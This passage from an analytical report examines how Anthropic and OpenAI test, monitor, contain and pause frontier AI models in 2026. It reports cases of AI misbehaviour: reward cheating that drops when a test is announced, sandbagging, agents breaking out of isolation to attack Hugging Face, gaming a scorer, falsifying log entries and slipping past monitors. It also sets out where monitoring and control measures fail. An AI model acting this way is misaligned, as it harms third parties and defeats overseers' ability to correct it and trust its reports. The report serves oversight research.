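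Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if claim 1 is false. This makes the argument weaker than the number of claims suggests. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the model has covert abilities that would defeat all three, they fail together at least 5% of the time, which is at least 50 times as often.

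By November there was some reason to doubt claim 1. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning entirely, or of writing a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The sources were anonymous and may have been describing models newer than Model 2. Still, Anthropic's argument assumes its models lack this ability to hide their reasoning, so the company would need to test for it again before applying the argument to a new model.

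Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought the arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz leans towards "medium" and doubts that any of these words has a strict definition. Without strict definitions, it is hard to say what finding would count as a failure.

### Whether the review can keep a model out

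Anthropic published the Risk Report too late for it to serve as a check before internal use. By then, staff were already using Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic conducts a separate review before using a model internally. Mowshowitz describes it as much shorter than the later review and mostly discussions among key people. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic began with limited use of Model 2 in places with better controls, so the process can at least restrict a model.

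It is not clear whether Anthropic's review can keep a new model out of internal use. The company's responsible scaling officer has to approve relevant deployment decisions, and that officer and the chief executive also sign off the Risk Report. But no test result in Anthropic's policy would oblige them to keep a model out. If a high-risk model enters use between two Risk Reports, the company only has to discuss afterwards whether the decision still looks reasonable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Model 2 had not been through the full tests and that some people inside the company contested the risk rating. Anthropic used the model anyway. The review therefore documents decisions and sometimes slows them, but it could block a model only if Anthropic specified at least one test result that rules out internal use and gave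 somebody the power to enforce that rule.

OpenAI took firmer action that month but explained less of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On August 18 its largest planned run was still on hold while staff trained and tested models at a smaller scale. A requirement during training has an advantage over a review of the finished model because it can stop the work before anyone has a powerful new tool they would hate to give up.

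OpenAI did not specify how much evidence is enough or who judges it. Small runs may also miss problems that appear only at full scale, a possibility Anthropic raises about its own models. Both companies have shown they will interrupt training when something looks wrong, but neither has published the standard a model must meet to pass.

OpenAI handled one unclear result well. Its tests of Astra, an upcoming model, did not establish that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, but OpenAI concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" such abilities. It then applied its strictest security rules to work involving Astra and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they complied.

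Tests that have become too easy also give unclear results. Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. For the same reason, its February case on automated research had already depended on the 16-person staff survey that METR criticised. A plan should count a near-perfect score on such a test as unclear, because that score can't show that a new model is still below a dangerous level of ability.

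### How tests can mislead

A model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue rewards by cheating, then gave it coding problems designed to tempt it. In the results that Mowshowitz quotes, the model cheated significantly less when the prompt described the exercise as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the test called for restraint. The same change in the prompt made no significant difference to the model before this training. Testers who announced their purpose would therefore have underestimated how much the trained model cheats.

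Believing that a situation is only a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

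Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because a company could otherwise dismiss any test failure by saying the model had recognised the test.

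Newer models did better, but the improvement is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether it came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of the incident when it published its August Risk Report, so the report's claim that known misalignment does little harm did not take them into account.

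A model may also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does this on a test of dangerous skills, the company will give it weaker safeguards than it needs. Conflicting scores can be a sign of sandbagging. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress, but 12.5 percentage points above it on CoBench. Mowshowitz suggests the innocent explanation that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it many general skills. A plan can require staff to check such explanations, for instance by briefly training the model on the skill in question. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably already had the ability.

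The model being tested, or a closely related one, may have helped to build or grade the test. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards. Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI does much of the analysis behind risk assessments, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. Claude reviewed the draft of the August Risk Report and, according to The Next Web, disclosed its own conflict of interest. Disclosing the conflict does not remove it, so people have to repeat the most important checks, using some tests that no model has seen.

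People make faulty tests too. Claude models broke into outside systems four times because a partner company's test environment had internet access by mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed some that it should have included. One of those contained a January incident that Anthropic discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It now asks its testing partners to check beforehand that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable, since a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

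### What 300 clean trials prove

Even a sound test, on a model that doesn't recognize it as a test, can't rule out a low failure rate. Suppose a model behaves well in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the company can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% but not lower ones, and a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 failures over a million sessions.

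As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million sessions would take about three million clean trials. The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model nearly always responds the same way each time it sees a scenario, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and can only rule out failure rates above about 10%.

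Common failures are easy to find if testers create the right situation. A problem that occurs in 9 of 43 runs, as in the institute's test, has about a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs. Testers therefore often learn more by adding new situations than by repeating old ones. If the model recognises every test, testers can't learn from clean results how it behaves at work, however many trials they run.

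The company can use this arithmetic to set the pass mark for autonomous research. If it expects 100,000 unattended sessions a month and can tolerate at most ten serious failures, the failure rate must be below one in 10,000. Showing that takes about 30,000 trials with no serious failures. A company that can't run that many trials has to allow fewer sessions or rely on monitoring after approval to catch the remaining failures.

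### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that any test will make their strongest models safe to release. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported on November 24, 2026, that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the safety problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

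Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. If a model stays internal, criminals can't misuse it as customers, and rivals can't use it to speed up their own work. Outsiders could still benefit through limited products in fields such as science and mathematics.

Withholding a model from release does nothing to prevent sabotage or inherited flaws, because the model stays where it can most affect its successors. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to do more security work. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, though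 a slower release does not by itself delay a model's use in research.

A model used only inside the company also lacks some of the safety evidence that public use provides. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage, it found several parts of the argument weak. It would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. A company therefore has to test an internal-only model more before using it in the research, and needs outside testers to provide some of the scrutiny that would otherwise come from the public.

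## Monitoring and containing the models that do research

A model that passes every gate can still fail while working, so someone has to catch failures as they happen. A plan has to state which activity the company logs, what share of it a monitor examines, how quickly an alert reaches a person, and who may pause the work. It also has to state what the models can access and how the company guards its chips and model weights. Several of these safeguards were missing when OpenAI had an incident in the summer of 2026.

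### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability but intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Agents running an internal research model did most of this, and others running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

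METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, though some refused.

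OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, responders discovered an administrator-level breach of the shared service. They rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for that response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed warnings and failed to act on them.

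OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and most internal coding, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the claim is little evidence of how they would handle a different kind. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim, since METR's investigation didn't cover how effective the safeguards were. An earlier page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which nobody did on June 27.

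Amodei, whose company has had similar but less severe incidents, argues that every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

### OpenAI's new terms

OpenAI described its new monitoring system in August. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more expensive AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has likely been violated, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

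The new default matters more than the time limit. On June 27, the staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it unless they could prove the alarm was false, which they could not have done because it was real.

The first 30 minutes begin when the monitor flags a problem, so a monitor that took a day to detect one could still meet the target. A plan should limit the total time from an agent's action to the pause, and the company should measure that time in unannounced drills. The plan also has to specify what happens if nobody answers the page. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically in that case.

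OpenAI requires this monitoring for models at least as capable as Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, and for Astra whenever it uses tools. The goal is to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the number of chips is fixed, the company loses about a sixth of its agents' output, because each unit of work now requires 1.2 units of computing power. A manager who is short of chips will be tempted to monitor less, so the plan should set the share of activity that monitors must cover and derive the computing budget for monitoring from that share.

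### What an hour's delay means

If both 30-minute periods run their full length, an hour passes between the first sign of trouble and the pause. In that hour, 1,000 agents do 1,000 hours of labour, or about six months of work for one full-time employee. If each agent acts every ten seconds, together they take 360,000 actions.

Delay does even more harm when agents can recruit one another. In the Hugging Face incident, according to METR, more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first post. If that took four hours, the number of participants grew about 2.7-fold every hour. Stopping only the agent that triggered an alert would accomplish little by then, because the others would already have what it shared. OpenAI is developing tools that let responders halt all workloads of a given type at once.

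The new terms might have changed what happened on July 19. The agents had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and other secrets and took control of a server. OpenAI's timeline puts the theft of the secrets at 14:43. Under the new terms, a pause would have been due by 13:03 if the system had rated the alert as severe.

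### How much of the activity anyone watches

Anthropic monitors different kinds of internal activity at very different rates. The first two columns below come from the August Risk Report, as tabulated by the blog rud.is (2026). The last column is the calculated chance that monitoring covers at least one of ten harmful exchanges, if the company samples exchanges independently.

| Internal activity | Share monitored | Chance of seeing at least one of ten |
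|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | 100% | 100% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 40% |
| Other activity with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% |

As with samples of code changes, this is better at detecting habits than single acts. The monitor can also miss the harm in an exchange it reviews. After its own security incidents, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

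Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets January 1, 2027, as the target for moving towards "eyes on everything", the company's name for its planned central logs of all critical AI development. These logs would be broader than OpenAI's planned common baseline of monitoring, which covers accounts, networks and the systems that control them. But the roadmap doesn't define "critical" or state how quickly anyone must act on a finding. Anthropic's policy describes the roadmap's targets as public goals, and the company adds that they "are not hard commitments".

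The October update reported no progress on this goal. Anthropic had expected to accomplish most of the goals in its roadmap by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. On November 10, about seven weeks before the records were due, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for such acceleration.

A company needs complete records because it can't search what it hasn't collected. Anthropic's first search for break-ins left out some transcripts, which the company found only while assembling material for METR.

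Agents must also be unable to change the records. METR found clear signs that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale as far as it could tell. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before it published its own. A plan can reduce dependence on any one log by requiring that a second record be taken from the network or the servers, kept where agents have no access, and regularly compared with the first.

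Anthropic no longer routinely runs one check that bears directly on successor models, which was to review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with its published principles for Claude. According to the Anthropic roadmap, the company stopped because the check found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching. That may be a sensible way to save effort, but before dropping such a check, a company should plant some flawed data and see whether the check catches it.

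### What the models can reach

In the July tests, the agents had no direct internet access but could use a shared service that did. OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It now requires high-risk code written by models to run inside virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network isolation. High-risk work has no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for specific workflows. OpenAI is also narrowing the default permissions of internal systems and adding controls to prevent any workload from changing its own network boundary.

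The main argument against these measures is that they slow research. In May, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure how much the isolation reduced productivity. It plans to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon, though it did not focus on corresponding physical security.

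The plan should require the company to match all chip use to approved work and to investigate the remainder. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, an unexplained 1% is 1,000 chips, enough for a good deal of research. In the Hugging Face incident, agents from separate tests pooled their work on a joint project that nobody had approved, using computing power that OpenAI had allotted to individual tasks. A budget for each agent would not have revealed this. Smaller budgets may still help, since agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

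Model weights need protection from outsiders, staff and the models themselves. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra lists encryption of saved versions among the protections for internal development. After the Hugging Face incident, the company locked down the weights of the research model's whole family by July 23, but it found and shut down another version on July 29. To withdraw a model quickly, a company needs an up-to-date list of every copy and everyone who can run one.

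Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights, which would make it harder for someone to secretly replace or alter a model. As part of this work, it began signing all of its internal model output, which has already caught one harmless fault. Its wider security programme aims to make "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. For models that can dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly level 4 of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but it does not commit to doing so alone.

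### Responsibility in teams of agents

Agents that behave well alone may not behave well as a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found across 12 tasks that groups of agents were better than single agents at reaching business goals but less aligned (*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, 2026). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026).

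Researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. They tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which of 100 patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the 28 sepsis cases, which meant at least 27, and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating just 27 patients, all with sepsis, would bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between meeting the safety target and meeting the cost limit.

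With Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or from the team's behaviour on a different task.

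Srinivasan and colleagues favour diffusion of responsibility as the explanation. Agents in teams kept to their own modules, tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix harm when they found it. Across all models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis task. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This is suggestive, but the AI system that labelled these behaviours was given each run's outcome beforehand, which may have biased its labels even though it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less well.

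Peer review and a group chat among the agents did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system that could change any file. This brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and close to that level on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

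The tasks were artificial and the models all came from one company, so a lab should repeat the experiment with its own research teams before relying on the result. A safety lead agent that can change any file is also a security risk in itself. One compromise is to let it inspect everything and halt the team's work, but to require human approval before it changes training or grading code.

People can diffuse responsibility too. OpenAI's team in May, its responders in June and its leaders in July each had some of the evidence, but none of them was responsible for combining it. The company now plans to specify which teams must respond to signs of misalignment, and who may pause the work or approve resuming it.

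### Whether AI can watch AI

Only AI can read this much activity, but an AI monitor may share the faults of the model it watches, especially if both come from the same developer. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse a thousand very long transcripts of Sol and its sibling model, and it called its AI analysts "often-unreliable". They missed several cases of falsified entries, including some by the agent that had started the message board. METR suspects that the activity was mostly too complicated for them to follow, a problem that can cause even an unbiased monitor to miss misconduct.

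The incident is also evidence that AI monitors can work. Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that they were doing something wrong. They acted on bad incentives anyway, but a monitor only has to recognise the behaviour and report it. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on some of the transcripts, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions. This kind of monitoring works only as long as models write down what they are doing, and OpenAI expects to rely on that less. Developers can also make the problem worse by rewarding models for satisfying the monitor. Anthropic says it modified a monitor for its training environments to avoid giving models that incentive.

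A plan should therefore not depend on AI monitors alone. The alerts of June 27 and July 19 both came from a security tool that watched network and account activity, not from a model reading transcripts. The company can also add a monitor from a different developer and test both monitors on the same planted cases. Suppose each misses 10 out of 100. If they miss only one case in common, together they catch 99. If they miss eight in common, they catch 92, which is only two more than either catches alone.

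## When to stop, and what must be shown before restarting

The monitoring rules let a responder pause a suspicious run for an hour or a night. A plan also has to state when the company will halt a whole line of work, such as all training of a successor, and what would justify restarting it. The company should write these conditions down before an incident, because the people deciding during one are often those whose project would stop, and they can easily see how far each lost day sets them back.

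A stopping condition has five parts. The trigger is the finding or event that starts the halt. The scope is the work that must stop and the work that may continue. The authority covers who can call the halt and who can end it, and these should be different people. The duration is the shortest time the halt can last and the date by which somebody must review it. The restart evidence is what the company has to show before work resumes.

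Each part depends on the others. If a plan sets a clear trigger for a halt but doesn't specify the evidence needed to restart, the halt will end when managers lose patience. If the halt's scope is too narrow, work will shift to whatever is still allowed. For example, a company that stops reinforcement learning but not pre-training will soon move its staff and chips to pre-training.

The table compares six measures that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted or proposed in 2026.

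| Measure | Trigger | What halts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face incident, and Astra's possible Critical cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | After two weeks for the first; after more evidence of alignment for the second |
| OpenAI's September pause | Unauthorised behaviour by agents | Training of the latest models | When OpenAI is confident in its added safeguards |
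| Anthropic's policy since February | A highly capable model, combined with a clear lead over competitors | Development, for no stated time | When the lead disappears, if not before |
| Anthropic's training delay | None, since it was a precaution | Pre-training of the next model | In January, or later if the company isn't satisfied |
| Anthropic's waiting period | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | That model's use in capabilities research | Automatically, after 14 days |
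| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI reaches an agreed level above human ability | Progress beyond that level | When a lab shows adequate safeguards |

### How OpenAI's pauses ended

Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each halted workload to decide whether it could safely resume. When the company later moved work on Astra into stricter environments, it prioritized safety and alignment research. This was sensible, because stopping safety research during a pause delays the evidence needed to end it.

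Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI found on August 7 that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. The company then slowed the model's development until safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. Fortune (2026) called the August measures the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. A written commitment therefore influenced the company's actions, at least for cyberattacks.

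Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after that finding. The new controls may well have justified the release. But OpenAI had not specified beforehand how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders had no fixed standard for judging the decision.

In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of several summer incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives another cause, a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access that month. Both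 may have contributed. A plan with named triggers would have made the reason for the pause clear.

OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards. Confidence alone is a poor restart condition. More usefully, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, within a week of the announcement. OpenAI also barred internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

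A determined attempt to break out is good evidence about containment, but it provides little evidence about why the models had crossed boundaries. OpenAI also ran the exercise itself. It did not announce the restart until October 23. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

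In October OpenAI said it had resumed training its most advanced models, but BNN Bloomberg does not report whether these included its largest planned run, which had been on hold since August. A plan can prevent this uncertainty by requiring a public entry for every halted item, with the date it resumed, the evidence for resuming and the name of the person who approved it. OpenAI will need such a record more than once, because it expects to pause again as AI develops.

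### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally promised that the company would pause training of more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

The remaining promise to delay development applies only while Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor. The promise therefore lapses if a rival catches up, even if Anthropic's model is as dangerous as before. Anthropic also has to judge its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic may not often have a clear lead.

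The change has a reasonable defence. A company that would abandon a promise under pressure is more honest if it admits this in advance, and a company that stops alone may leave a less careful one in the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a leading company can move others towards better practices more effectively than one that has fallen behind. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because the benefits are great. Amodei also believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

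This last promise does not depend on competitors, but it takes effect only if Anthropic's leaders change their minds. Anthropic could make it much stronger by naming some findings that would lead them to do so, such as a successor that hides its goals from every available test.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist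 Steven Pinker.

The signers range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. That breadth strengthens their charge that Anthropic's words and actions conflict, but it makes the statement less useful as advice because the signers may want opposite remedies.

### Delaying a training run

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced a training delay and a waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve the quality of its alignment. No security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the start moved from November to January, and that the company will wait longer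 if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

The delay has a good default, since the run stays on hold until the company is satisfied. It lacks a published standard for satisfaction.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks it matters much less. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) says the group's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so a run that begins in January can use whatever the company learned in the meantime.

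Both can be right, because a six-week delay may erase much of a company's lead over a rival while barely affecting when the technology arrives. A plan that aims to slow self-improvement therefore has to slow the research, or the use of new models in that research, as well as the training run.

### What a waiting period can achieve

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this waiting period an experiment and may lengthen it. For the whole industry, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified government agency could extend substantially.

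If a company takes *T* days to build each new model with the help of the last one, and all that work stops during a wait of *w* days, each cycle takes *T* + *w* days. The number of generations per year then falls by the fraction *w* / (*T* + *w*), which is the most that such a wait could achieve.

| Wait | Largest cut if a cycle takes 90 days | Largest cut if a cycle takes 30 days | Most generations per year, even if building took no time |
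|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 32% | 26 |
| 60 days | 40% | 67% | 6 |
| 90 days | 50% | 75% | 4 |

A fixed wait acts as a speed limit because it takes up a larger share of a shorter development cycle, so it slows development most when development is fastest.

The real effect is smaller because the older model keeps working during the wait. If the new model would do research *g* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days sets research back by only *w*(1 − 1/*g*) days. If the new model is 20% faster, the old model does in 60 days what the new one would have done in 50, so the company loses ten days. A 90-day cycle becomes a 100-day cycle, and generations per year fall by 10%, not 40%. With a 14-day wait, they fall by only about 2.5%.

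If the new model would double the speed of research, the cuts rise to 25% for a 60-day wait and about 7% for a 14-day wait. The wait sets a company back only a little when models improve gradually, but more when a new model is a large leap, which is also when people most need time to examine it.

A wait slows the growth of research ability but does not stop the loop from feeding itself. In Burtsev's terms, it lengthens the delay before an improvement returns in a successor but leaves the reproduction number *R* unchanged. With *R* at 1.2 and a three-month cycle, the limit on growth would fall from a factor of 2.07 a year to about 1.9 with a 14-day wait and about 1.6 with a 60-day wait.

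Lifland also projects modest effects. If a company kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and the figures for the longer wait generously assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice, but wants a longer one.

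The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to a system Anthropic could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that system by 84 days. This assumes that nothing useful happens during the waits, so 84 days is an upper limit, and Häggström suspects that six generations may be far too many.

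The wording also leaves room for evasion, even by well-meaning staff. Post-training can continue for months, so it isn't obvious when training ends, and a team could use a version of the model saved before then. Several modest upgrades might together advance the frontier substantially, even if none does so alone. And "research aimed at improving the capabilities" may not cover a model that generates training data for its successor or reviews its graders as part of safety work.

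A stricter rule would start the 14-day wait when the final version has passed its tests. During the wait, that model, its saved versions and any smaller model trained on its outputs could not touch a successor's data, graders, code or tests. The company would compare each upgrade with the last model to complete a full wait, so that small changes are counted together. It would also use the wait for work that needs people, such as comprehension audits.

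### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want labs to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could go beyond each limit only by showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

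Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, a lab that learned nothing would have to stay at its current level of ability, whereas a waiting period would end regardless. Holding the lab there is the right default for a dangerous step, but it requires a measure of ability, a standard for safeguards and a judge, and labs have agreed on none of these. Perplexity, the measure Altman and Brockman suggest, misses gains from post-training. The proposal also binds nobody, including OpenAI, until rivals sign up.

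Amodei's proposed rule for pacing the frontier would similarly block models that reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Lifland disagrees and prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is easier to verify, because an inspector can count chips without judging whether a model is safe. It would have to tighten over time, though, since better algorithms let a company do more with the same chips.

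### The case against stopping alone

In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter on pacing the frontier. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" makes it too risky for any lab to slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Fortune (2026) explained that labs wanted neutral guidance with government backing because a company that slowed alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

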